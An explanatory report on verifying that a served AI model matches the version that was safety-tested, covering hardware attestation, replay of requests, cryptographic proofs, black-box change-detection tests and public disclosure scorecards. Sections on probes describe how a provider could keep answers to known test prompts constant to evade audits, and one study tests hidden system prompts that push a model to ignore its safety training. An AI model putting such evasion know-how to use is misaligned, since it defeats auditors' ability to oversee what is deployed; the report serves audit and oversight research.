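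Nevada's Gaming Control Board approves slot machine programs before casinos can use them, and its agents check machines on the casino floor. Operators have a direct financial reason to cheat. In 1989 the board acted against American Coin, which ran video poker machines whose programs kept players from winning the top jackpots.

The board also employed a cheat, Ronald Harris, who tested gaming software and in the early 1990s secretly altered slot machines so that a particular sequence of coins triggered a payout. Routine inspections did not expose the scheme, which came to light in 1995 after an accomplice's $100,000 keno win made an Atlantic City casino suspicious. Someone who controls both the software and the means of checking it can defeat a hash comparison, and at an AI developer the same engineers may well control both.

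### How hardware attestation works

If an auditor asks a server to hash its own software, altered software could simply return the approved hash. Hardware attestation avoids this by having the processor make the measurement:

1. The processor starts a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose memory it encrypts and isolates from the rest of the machine, including from administrators.
2. The processor measures what the environment loads as it starts, by hashing the firmware, the operating system and the startup settings.
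3. A verifier, such as a program on the user's computer, sends a random number. The processor puts it in a report with the measurements and a public key that belongs to the environment, and signs the report with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the random number, which shows that the report is new, and compares the measurements with published values.
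5. If everything matches, the verifier encrypts the request with the public key from the report, so only the environment it has just checked can read it.

These steps alone do not cover the model, because the server loads the weights from disk after the measurement. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells attested AI services, solves this by putting the root hash of the weights in the startup settings. The operating system then checks each block against that hash as it reads it, and rejects any block that does not match. The signed report therefore commits the server to a set of weights that it has not yet loaded. In Tinfoil's benchmarks, loading a model from a fast disk took about 80% longer with these checks, but the model then ran at full speed.

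The method also works for secret weights. Users can't tell which weights the root hash represents, but they can check whether it is the same as last week. An auditor who has tested those weights can tell users which hash to expect.

Attestation reduces the need to trust the operator, but users still have to trust the chip manufacturer to have designed the protection well and kept its signing keys secret. They also rely on whoever reviewed the published software, since the processor will sign the measurements of a badly written program too. Ristea and Mavroudis note that attestation does not protect against a provider that controls the whole attestation system.

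That last condition could matter at Google, which designs its own AI chips (TPUs) and runs them in its own cloud. In November it announced the TPU 8tx, which it and AMD call the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing. According to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, the protection relies on AMD's host processors, so an outside company is involved, but key security details remain unpublished.

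Confidential computing slows inference modestly. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) measured a 4–8% loss in throughput on NVIDIA's H100 chips. On the newer B200, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Confidential.ai, 2026) found a loss of 1–3% with well-configured software and 30–40% with standard settings. Ristea and Mavroudis see engineering work and key management as the larger obstacle.

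### Apple's public log and other services

Apple uses attestation in the service that handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that the company publishes the measurements of all code that runs on its servers in a public log, from which nobody can remove an entry undetected. The user's device encrypts a request only for servers whose attested measurements match a release in the log. If an engineer installed an unlogged version on one server, users' devices would not send that server any requests.

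This is more thorough than inspecting 300 servers, because the device makes the comparison before it sends any data. The log also gives researchers a history of the software. However, Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish each software image, so a version could be in use for weeks before outsiders can examine it.

Apple also checks the hardware. It takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing it, and an outside observer monitors further checks at the data center. An independent auditor reports every quarter on how Apple sets up and verifies the servers, but Apple notes that the auditor gives no assurance about the AI services themselves. An outsider can therefore get good evidence of which software handled a request without learning whether that software gives safe answers.

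In June, Apple announced that it was extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centers and NVIDIA's chips. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that attestation there relies on at least two independent manufacturers for components that could leak user data, so compromising one manufacturer should not be enough to defeat it. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer.

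Smaller companies offer similar checks. Tinfoil lists the hashes of its firmware, system image and weights in a public file, which is close to a release manifest, and records the resulting measurements in a public log. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes how business customers can check a server before sending it data. Cohere also shows the results as a green shield in its app, but warns that the display does not prove which environment handled a particular request.

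The quality of these checks varies widely. *Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry, tests several services every day. In a snapshot from May 2026, only one of its 22 entries passed every automated check. Some of the others failed because a server timed out or no longer offered the model. But on one group of servers, the operator could log in with full control, which defeats much of the purpose of private inference. On 5 May, an automated comparison of attested and requested model names showed that one service was answering requests for DeepSeek-V3.1 with a Qwen model.

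A valid report can also cover less than customers assume. *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (Bednar, 2026) examined a service sold by Venice and found that the attestation did not cover the serving software or the weights. The attestation was useful evidence about privacy, but an auditor could not have used it to identify the model.

Outsiders know less about the largest developers' systems. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes Google's Private AI Compute as hard to verify because Google has not published the programs for inspection. It describes Anthropic's white paper on the subject as only a high-level overview.

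Attestation can also help with the functional audit. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a protected environment in which an auditor supplies the tests and a developer supplies the weights, and neither sees the other's material. The attestation report identifies the weights that were tested. If the production servers later attest to the same root hash, the auditor has direct evidence that users are getting those weights. In a trial with GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, the protection added 33–38% to the running time when the auditor also used tools to examine the model's internal activity.

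### Anthropic's serving faults in 2025

In August and September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. In its postmortem, Anthropic traced the complaints to three overlapping faults in its serving infrastructure.

One was a routing error that sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a longer context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. According to the postmortem, it began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made it much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%, as the software news site InfoQ (2025) reported. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so some users had the problem repeatedly while others never noticed it.

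On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a faulty configuration on its TPU servers, which caused errors when the models generated text. This affected Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, and others got code with obvious syntax errors.

The remaining fault came from the compiler, the program that translates the serving code into instructions for the TPU chip. Before choosing a token, the server narrows the options to the most likely ones. A change to this step exposed a compiler bug, which sometimes caused the server to leave out the most likely token. The bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

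Anthropic was running Claude on three kinds of hardware, and the faults had different symptoms on each. This made the complaints look inconsistent and slowed the diagnosis.

None of the faults changed the weights, so hashing the weights would not have revealed them. Inspecting the TPU servers' settings could have caught the faulty configuration, if Anthropic had a record of the right one. Configuration stamps on each request could have shown that some Sonnet 4 requests were reaching the wrong servers. The compiler bug was harder to catch, because an auditor could have found the approved code and compiler on every server and passed them all. Finding it required examining the servers' output.

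### Replaying requests

An auditor can look for such faults by replaying past requests on a trusted copy of the configuration and comparing the answers. This is difficult because identical weights can give different answers to the same request.

The cause is rounding. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds the result to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of their additions can depend on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the server is handling together. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and therefore the rest of the answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the same request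 to a Qwen model produced 80 different answers in 1,000 runs, even though the software always picked the most likely token.

Image-recognition models have this problem too. *Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning* (Li, 2025) ran each model with the same weights on different software, and 188 of 672 comparisons failed. Allowing differences a thousand times larger barely raised the pass rate, so an auditor can't always solve the problem by tolerating small errors.

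Karvonen and colleagues found a way to replay answers despite the rounding. A server usually picks tokens partly at random, using numbers it generates from a starting value called a seed. The auditor uses the same seed and feeds the original request and answer into the trusted copy. At each position, the copy calculates which token it would have picked next, given the original text up to that point, so one early difference does not spoil the rest of the comparison.

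Let z(t) be the model's score for token t plus the random amount that the seed assigns to it. If the server picked token s and the trusted copy picks token v, the divergence is

z(v) − z(s).

The score for each token is zero when the server's token matches the auditor's, usually small when they differ because of rounding, and often larger when something is wrong. The auditor averages the score over many tokens and compares the average with results from servers known to be correct. In the experiments, over 98% of tokens matched exactly, and 300 tokens were enough to distinguish 4-bit weights from the correct ones almost perfectly. Smaller changes, such as slightly more random word choice, were harder to detect when the server and the auditor used different chips.

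The sampling formula for servers also applies to requests. If replay could detect every affected request, an auditor who replayed 18 random Sonnet 4 requests from the worst hour would have had a 95% chance of catching Anthropic's routing error. In early August, when the error affected 0.8% of requests, the auditor would have needed 373 for the same chance. Replaying so few requests takes little compute, but the developer has to keep the requests, answers and seeds, which may conflict with its promises to delete users' data.

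Newer serving software can remove the randomness from rounding. On a fixed type of chip, it can perform the additions in the same order however many requests it is handling, so a replay should match exactly. *LLM-42* (2026) describes another method, in which the server generates text at normal speed, recalculates each short stretch in a consistent way, and releases it to the user only if the two results agree. *EigenAI* (2026) uses exact repetition to check a service's work. With such a system, an auditor can treat a single wrong token as a finding, without a statistical threshold. The auditor still needs the same type of chip and the same software, and if the auditor's copy has the same compiler bug as the service, it will repeat the error and the replay won't reveal it.

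### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof can show that a particular set of weights produced an answer, without requiring the user to trust a chip or have a copy of the model. The developer publishes a short commitment to the weights, similar to a hash, and computes a proof for each answer. Anyone can check the proof against the commitment. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the weights.

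Producing the proofs used to take far too long for everyday use, but proving times have fallen quickly. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) cites an earlier system that took close to 15 minutes for one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves a 4,096-token sequence from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about 6 cents. Proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and the proof does not hide the weights. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that does hide them. It processes about 111 tokens per second for a 400-billion-parameter model, though by default each proof checks only one token of the answer.

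Both systems replace the model's usual arithmetic with exact integer arithmetic, which can change its answers. The integer version in Sable picked the same next token as the original model at 86.3% of positions. The developer would therefore have to serve the integer version to users and repeat its safety tests on it. Otherwise, the proof would cover a different configuration from the one tested. A proof of the model's calculation also doesn't cover any separate safety filter.

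Proving only part of each calculation takes less computation. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) divided the calculation of a 70-billion-parameter model into 163 parts, recorded the values passed between them, and proved the first and last parts plus three others chosen at random. If one of the other 161 parts is wrong, an audit has a 1.9% chance of catching the error, and reaching a 95% chance would take 160 independent audits.

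The developer must also commit to its records before it learns which parts the auditor will check. Otherwise it could keep making new records until the random choice missed the false part. In a test on a small model, each attempt took only 12.5 milliseconds. M's auditor freezes the list of servers before the draw for the same reason.

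## Detecting a changed model from outside

Inspections, replays and proofs all need the developer's cooperation. A customer, researcher or regulator with only API access can send requests and read the answers, and some services also return the probabilities the model assigned to its words. Outsiders can detect many changes this way, because almost any change to the weights slightly alters how often the model picks each word, but they can rarely tell what changed.

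### Which model it is, and whether it has changed

Someone testing a service from outside may want to know which of two models it is running. For example, a customer who pays a reseller for a large model might suspect that the answers come from a smaller one. A tester may instead want to know whether the model has changed since last month, even though the developer still considers it the same model. Ristea and Mavroudis warn that a method for telling models apart may miss such a change, because it typically pools many answers to average out the variation within each model, which a tester looking for a change needs to see.

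An auditor of M mostly needs to know whether M has changed. C1, C2 and C3 were all M, so a test that correctly identified the model as M would give the same result for each.

A test for changes also needs reference answers. If the weights are public, the auditor can run the model and collect these answers at any time. Otherwise, the auditor has to save answers from the API and compare later ones with them. It is better to save the first answers during the safety tests, because comparisons with answers saved after release can't reveal whether the released version differs from the tested one.

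### Identifying a model with eight queries

Asking a model for its name is an unreliable way to identify it. SOLAR-10.7B, for example, identifies itself as GPT-3. Such mistakes usually happen because the training data included text from other companies' models. A system prompt can also make a model give a false name.

In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) found that even false answers can be distinctive. They looked for queries whose answers differ greatly between models but change little when the system prompt or the randomness setting changes. Questions about who created the model work well, and so do harmful requests, because each model refuses in its own way.

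A small classifier trained on the answers of 42 model versions identified the right version 95.3% of the time with eight queries and about 90% with three. The tests used system prompts and settings that were not in its training data. When a model was left out of training and its answers were only added to the database afterwards, accuracy was 81%. A separate classifier for recognizing models that are not in the database was right about 82% of the time.

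The classifier did worst on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which it often confused with Smaug, a fine-tuned version of the same model. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) found that LLMmap ranked the correct parent first for only five of 22 models derived from others. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, so an auditor should not treat a match with the original as evidence that the refusals are intact.

### Comparing two sets of answers

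*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as a comparison of two samples. Suppose M's auditor saved ten answers to each of 25 prompts in June and collects the same number in July. The answers will differ even if M has not changed, because M's output is partly random. The auditor therefore tests whether June answers differ from July answers more than answers from the same month differ from each other.

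Let A(X, Y) be the average number of positions at which an answer from month X and an answer from month Y to the same prompt have the same token. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

MMD = A(June, June) + A(July, July) − 2 × A(June, July).

If two answers match at 12 of 50 positions on average, whichever months they come from, the result is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If answers from the same month still match at 12 positions but June and July answers match each other at only 9, the result is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To find out whether 6 is unusually large, the auditor mixes all the answers for each prompt, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of these shuffles give 6 or more, the auditor reports a change. With this threshold, the auditor will wrongly report a change in an unchanged model about 5% of the time.

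Gao and colleagues tested whether changes to five Mistral and Llama models could be detected from the models' continuations of short Wikipedia passages. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for quantized and watermarked versions. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a provider recognize its model's text.) It detected a change from 32-bit to 16-bit weights much less often. It detected fine-tuning on computer code more than half the time, even though the prompts were unrelated to code. Among 13 models, it detected every swap except some between closely related Llama models, which it detected about three-quarters of the time.

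The rank-based uniformity test of Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, requires a local copy of the genuine model, which usually limits it to published weights. It has four steps:

1. The auditor sends a prompt to the API once and to the local copy 100 times.
2. The local copy scores every answer by how unexpected its words are. The score depends on how far down the copy's list of likely next tokens each token was.
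3. The auditor finds where the API's answer ranks among the 100 local answers, as a fraction from 0 to 1.
4. The auditor repeats this for 100 prompts.

If the two models are the same, the fractions should spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about ten in each tenth. The auditor measures the unevenness with the Cramér–von Mises statistic,

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r(i)]²,

where n is the number of prompts and r(i) is the i-th smallest fraction. The first term in the brackets is where that fraction would be if the spread were perfectly even, so a larger total is stronger evidence of a difference.

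Zhu and colleagues simulated a provider that sends some of its requests to another version of a model. They varied the share of requests sent there from 0% to 100% and averaged the detection rate over that range. The average was between 39% and 64% for 4-bit versions of three small models, and 86% to 90% for hidden system prompts that encourage a model to ignore its safety training. For 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, it was about 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate.

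They also measured false alarms by running the same model on two types of chip. The false alarm rate was 6–9% for the rank test and 8–14% for the MMD test, compared with a nominal 5% for both. Formatting can cause false alarms too. One service left out the space at the start of each Mistral answer, which shifted every character, and the MMD test reported a difference every time. Once the researchers restored the space, the rate fell to 21%.

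### Watching a single token

Running such tests every hour gets expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, reduced the cost by sending only the letter "x" and asking for one token in reply. They ignore which token comes back and record the log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest first tokens. These vary slightly from one request to the next because of rounding, so the test compares averages:

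S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|,

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the two periods and n is the number of tokens. Shuffling the samples again shows whether S is unusually large.

Researchers tested log-probability tracking on 290 altered versions of five small models, made by fine-tuning, deleting some weights or adding random noise. The method had an AUC of 0.915, where AUC is the chance that a changed model gets a higher test result than an unchanged one. Guessing would score 0.5. The MMD test scored 0.670, but many of the alterations were deliberately tiny, so this does not mean it misses large ones. Log-probability tracking could often detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. It was less reliable at detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that needs less computation and changes the weights much less.

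The main obstacle is access. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 23% of the working endpoints returned log probabilities.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) therefore developed a version that needs only the token itself. At the lowest randomness setting, a model normally gives the same first token every time it receives the same input. But for some inputs, two tokens are almost tied, and tiny rounding differences decide between them. Even a slight change to the weights can break the tie. The researchers find these "border inputs" by sending short random inputs three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer.

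Suppose M answers one of its border inputs with "The" and "A" equally often. After an update, it might answer "The" every time. With only three samples, an unchanged model would also give three identical answers one time in four (2 × (1/2)³), so one border input isn't enough. With five border inputs, an unchanged model would give three identical answers on all five only once in 1,024 checks. Hourly checks would still produce eight or nine false alarms a year, so the auditor should collect more samples before reporting a change. When the researchers monitored commercial services, they counted a change only if it lasted at least four days.

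In laboratory tests on nine models, this method scored an AUC of 0.9, while the best text-only rival scored 0.61 at the same cost. The researchers found border inputs on 73–78% of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how hard they searched. The method does not work if the provider hides the first token, as some do with reasoning models.

The yearly costs in the table assume hourly sampling at the prices of GPT-4.1.

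| Method | Access needed | Requests per test | Models tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | Text answers | 8 | 42 | Eight short requests |
| MMD test | Text answers and a reference sample | 200–250 | 5 for quantization, 13 for swaps | Under $1 per audit |
| Rank test | Text answers and a local copy of the model | 100 | 5 | 100 short requests, plus 10,000 local answers |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | 10 | 5, in 290 versions | $0.14 a year |
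| Border inputs | First token at the lowest randomness setting | 15 | 9 | $2.20 a year |

### Changes that these tests miss

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* whether such tests still work when a provider substitutes a similar model or tries to hide the substitution. They trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of its 8-bit version, and the classifiers were right about half the time, which is what chance would give. Benchmark scores did not help much either. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%.

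The MMD test could detect an 8-bit version of a 70-billion-parameter model when all the answers came from it. When only 20% did, the detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate. On smaller models, the detection rate stayed below 20% even with complete substitution. Gao and colleagues reported better results, so an auditor should measure a test's detection rate on the model in question. Cai and colleagues concluded that text-only tests are unreliable against subtle or disguised substitutions. They found log probabilities more informative but often unavailable, and considered hardware attestation the most robust option if providers adopt it.

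A developer may also mix versions without intending to deceive anyone. In June, M's developer gave a new filter to 10% of users. An auditor with one account would most likely have seen only the old filter. As with the sampling of servers, 29 randomly assigned accounts would give a 95% chance that at least one had the new filter. When a service mixes versions request by request, the auditor can try to estimate the proportion of each. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) presents a way to do this when auditing companies that resell access to models, tested on 16 models.

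Very short probes can also miss a change of filter. The new filter missed Portuguese requests for help with weapons, but neither filter would react to the letter "x", so log-probability tracking would probably have shown no change. A move to a different type of chip, however, might set off an alarm without making M less safe. An auditor who cares about safety should therefore add prompts in several languages that the filter only just blocks or only just allows, and compare the refusal rates. The inference budget may also need its own test. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) proposes one for reasoning effort that needs no reference model.

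### Public and private probes

A provider that knows an auditor's test prompts (probes) can keep its answers to them constant while the rest of the service changes. Ristea and Mavroudis argue that no test based on probes can catch a provider that has optimized against it. A provider could also do this without intending to deceive, for example if its engineers use a well-known set of probes to check that each update behaves like the last.

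Pasquini and colleagues found that LLMmap's accuracy fell by more than half when an application recognized two types of query and altered its answers to them. Accuracy largely recovered when they switched to other types of query. The cheapest tests are probably the easiest to recognize, since few customers send a single letter and ask for one token back. Zhu and colleagues used prompts from real conversations and sent each one only once, which is harder to spot. However, they did not test their method against a provider that fully understood it.

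An auditor can combine public probes with private ones that change regularly. Anyone, including the developer, can repeat the public probes and compare the results over several years. The auditor uses the private probes to check whether the public results are representative. If the public probes show no change in the model but the private ones show a large change, the auditor has good reason to ask the developer why.

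The auditor has to keep replacing private probes, because the developer receives each one as soon as the auditor uses it. Ristea and Mavroudis also recommend making probes look like ordinary traffic and sending them from different accounts and places.

Probes are hard to replace because a new probe has no earlier answer to compare with. The auditor could collect answers to several thousand probes at the start and use a different hundred each month. The developer would have seen them all once, but would not know which ones to expect again. It would be better for the developer to keep the tested version available to the auditor, who could then get reference answers to new probes at any time. That requires the developer's cooperation, and the auditor would need to check the hash of the retained weights.

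The public also has to trust that the auditor did not choose the private probes after seeing the results. The auditor can publish a hash of the probe list combined with a random string before the test, then publish the list and the string once the probes are retired, so that anyone can check them against the hash.

### What an auditor can conclude

A positive result means that the service's answers to these probes differ from the reference answers by more than chance would normally explain. It does not show which part of the configuration changed, whether the service became less safe, or whether anyone meant to hide the change.

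A single positive result may also be a false alarm. Suppose a test detects 77% of changes and has a 5% false-alarm rate, and the model changes in one month out of 20. In 1,000 monthly checks, the test would detect about 39 of the 50 changes and raise about 48 false alarms, so more than half of its positive results would be wrong. If the auditor repeats each positive test with new samples and reports only those that are positive again, about 30 real changes and two false alarms remain. Repetition does not remove a systematic error such as the missing space in the Mistral answers, so the auditor should also read some of the answers.

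An auditor who confirms a difference has enough evidence to ask the developer which entry in its ledger explains it. Until the developer answers, the auditor should qualify any application of the old safety results to the current service. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when one fails, with continuous monitoring of API behavior to detect when that happens.

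After a negative result, the auditor can say only that the test found no difference with these probes and accounts on these dates. The report should include the test's detection rate for changes of various sizes, because a negative result means little if the test would have missed most 8-bit versions. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used both LLMmap and the MMD test on unofficial resellers, cautions that passing the MMD test does not certify that a service is faithful to the official model.

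A negative result is some evidence that the safety tests still apply if the reference answers came from the configuration used in those tests. If the answers came from last month's API, the result is evidence only about the past month. The auditor could not sign a physical audit of M in either case, because a different configuration might have given the same answers.

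## What public records show about tested and served models

A developer's public documents might explain a change that an outsider detects in a hosted model, if they identify the version tested for each safety result and the version now in service. Otherwise, the outsider has to ask the developer. Four studies from 2026 examined how much outsiders can learn from public documents and ordinary API access.

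All four studies measure what an outsider can verify. M's developer could keep perfect records, publish none of them, and do as badly in these studies as a company with no records. A bad result is therefore evidence of poor disclosure, but only weak evidence that a company manages its releases carelessly.

### Twenty-nine questions for nine developers

In August, Abraham and Bucknall published a scorecard for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Its 29 questions cover version names, change logs, differences between chatbots and APIs, retirement policies, safety evaluations, reproducibility and outside monitoring. One researcher answered them from public documents and standard API access, and recorded a source, date and quotation for each score. When every company scored zero on a question, the researchers searched for counterexamples before accepting the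 result.

The companies averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%, with a range from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. These totals are hard to interpret, because a machine-readable change log earns points in the same way as identifying the tested model. The answers to individual questions are more useful to an auditor:

| What an outsider can find | Companies |
|---|---|
| Versions or dates in the API's model names | 9 of 9 |
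| Release notes or a change log | 8 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| A documented way to request a fixed snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| A list of which snapshot each general name currently means | 2 of 9 |
| Safety-relevant changes marked in the release notes | 2 of 9 |
| A safety report that names a fixed snapshot customers can call | 1 of 9 |
| A way to trace an API response to the evaluation of the version that produced it | 0 of 9 |
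| The snapshot behind the company's chatbot | 0 of 7 |

Most of the companies publish both version names and safety results, but almost none connect the two. Anthropic is the exception, in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7. Even in that case, the developer supplies the model name in an API response, and outsiders cannot check that the weights, system prompt and filters behind the name are the ones that were tested.

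Abraham and Bucknall call the missing link between tested and served models a chain of custody, the courts' term for the record of who has held a piece of evidence. They checked whether each developer's latest safety evaluation uniquely identified the tested version, whether customers could still call that version, and whether the method was described well enough for someone to repeat the test. They found no complete chain at any of the nine companies.

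They also looked for usage policies tied to specific model versions and found none. This gap seems less serious because a service-wide policy covers every version, so an auditor with dated copies could work out which rules applied during a test.

Good release notes can make up for reusing a model name across releases. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in 19 months. A customer who relied on the name alone would have missed the changes, but an auditor could use the release notes to work out which release the name referred to on a given day. Changes to chatbots are harder to track. Of the seven companies that offer both a chatbot and an API, only Mistral includes chatbot changes in its release notes for developers.

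Some of the study's figures are inconsistent. The text says that four companies document changes in the behavior of existing versions, but the count beside it is three. It also calls Cohere the highest scorer, although OpenAI has 23 points and Cohere has 22. Cohere leads only by percentage, because the two questions about chatbots did not apply to it, which lowered its maximum to 35. The 44.4% average comes from dividing every company's points by 37, but the nine listed percentages average 45.0%. Anthropic received a full point for identifying the tested snapshot, though Abraham and Bucknall say it only partially met that criterion. These discrepancies do not affect the main finding, which depends on the scores of zero.

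A larger weakness is that only one person scored the companies. A co-author later checked whether the evidence justified each score but did not score them independently, so nobody knows how often two raters would agree. They would probably agree on whether a model name contains a date, but less often on whether a company adequately describes safety differences between versions. Meta's API was also in preview or behind a waiting list for part of the study, which limited what the researchers could check.

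Abraham and Bucknall report no replies from the companies and caution that a low score is not evidence of misconduct. They consulted many of the documents in May, so the study does not cover newer system cards such as those for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

### The same model from another company

Many customers get a model from a hosting company rather than from its developer. Abraham and Bucknall scored seven hosts on whether they identify the underlying model version, disclose details such as numerical precision, offer fixed identifiers, and keep records of past deployments. Fireworks AI scored two out of four. The other six, including Amazon's Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI, scored three.

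These scores are too generous for an auditor who cares about numerical precision. Of the six hosts with three points, only Together AI discloses the precision of each model, with formats ranging from 4-bit to 16-bit. Abraham and Bucknall reasonably conclude that the other hosts could disclose theirs too. A customer would still need attestation or a behavioral test to confirm a disclosed format.

Hosts can also add their own safeguards. By default, Azure puts a content filter around OpenAI's GPT-5 models that OpenAI's own API does not have. A refusal rate measured through one of these services may therefore be wrong for the other, even if both run the same weights.

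Retirement dates also differ between platforms. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Bedrock listed it until 10 September. Anyone who read only Anthropic's documents would have thought the model was no longer in use. The delay could give an auditor 143 more days to repeat a test on the old model, though on Amazon's serving stack.

A host may even return a different model under the old name. In January, Together AI began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a newer model with about twice as many parameters, according to Chauvin in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*. Together announced the switch, but a customer who missed the announcement would have had little reason to suspect that the answers came from another model, since the name they requested included a version number.

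### Contracts that restrict testing

If documents don't show which version is in service, an outsider can test the service directly, but the contract may restrict such testing. Abraham and Bucknall report that six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking.

Of the six companies, only Cohere mentions benchmarking explicitly in its terms, which prohibit use of the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses about competing products, which Abraham and Bucknall think could plausibly extend to benchmarking. The count of six therefore includes five companies whose terms are unclear. A university's lawyers might hesitate to approve a study of refusal rates under these clauses, even though the research team is not building a rival product. Together AI, the one host that discloses precision, prohibits "competitive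 analysis or benchmarking".

In the one example of a developer enforcing such a clause, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025. Press reports at the time listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Because OpenAI is a direct competitor, the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat an independent auditor.

Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbor for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. To qualify, testers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the developer within a set time. The safe harbor would accompany their proposed rules on which changes call for disclosure or new tests.

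### A second review, with tests of live services

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, covers the public documents of seven developers and six hosts. To have a full chain of custody, a company had to publish three things:

- a version identifier for the model it evaluated
- an identifier for the served version that customers can see through the API
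- a clear account of which changes in behavior lead to new tests or narrow the earlier safety claims.

None of the 13 companies met the full standard. This agrees with Abraham and Bucknall's result, but the two studies used different standards. A company that correctly identified every version would still fail the standard used here if it had no public policy on retesting. The agreement is also weaker support than it would be if the studies used different kinds of evidence, since both rely mainly on what companies publish.

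The researchers added four small tests of live services. In one, they looked at answers that steer the user away from a harmful request without openly refusing it. A test that counts only refusals could record such an answer as a failure, although the user got no harmful help. In the other three, behavior varied between endpoints for DeepSeek V3, between languages within one deployment, and over 30 days with settings meant to remove randomness.

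Not all of these differences suggest that a company changed its model. The same configuration can behave differently in English and Portuguese, so the language result is mainly a reason to test in more languages. The differences across endpoints and over time are more relevant to a physical audit, but they have several possible explanations. The weights, a filter or the host's software may have changed, and rounding can alter some answers even with fixed settings. The researchers say they could not cleanly attribute the differences, because no public record ties the live service to a particular tested version.

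Reviews of public documents also depend on the documents being accurate. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) describes 270 API calls that checked whether request settings worked as several providers described them, and reports four contradictions. Two settings that the providers were supposed to ignore caused errors, one answer ran to about 39 times a supposedly strict length limit, and a field that should have contained a value came back empty. A reviewer could easily credit a company with a feature that does not work, or overlook one that works but is undocumented.

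### What OpenAI's changing labels mean

In the same tests, when a customer requested a dated snapshot, the API consistently returned that snapshot's name. OpenAI's backend label, system_fingerprint, was more detailed, and the company advised developers to treat a new value as a sign that the backend had changed.

Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these values between 11 March and 10 May 2026, in batches of 100 identical requests, with 11,600 values for each of the six model names.

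| Requested name | Different values | Share of the most common value |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 77 | 14.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4.1 | 223 | 7.2% |

Four of these names are dated snapshots, which customers choose because they expect the model to stay the same. Even for the steadiest, gpt-4o-2024-05-13, two responses picked at random from the two months would have different values at least 81% of the time, because the chance of a match cannot exceed the share of the most common value. An auditor who saved one value during the safety tests would therefore usually see a different one later, whether or not anything important had changed.

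A new value shows that OpenAI's label for the backend has changed. It does not prove that the weights or the model's behavior changed, because OpenAI has not explained exactly what the label covers. A different type of chip or a new version of the serving software might be enough to change the label. An unchanged value would not prove that the configuration stayed the same either, since the label might not cover the safety filter.

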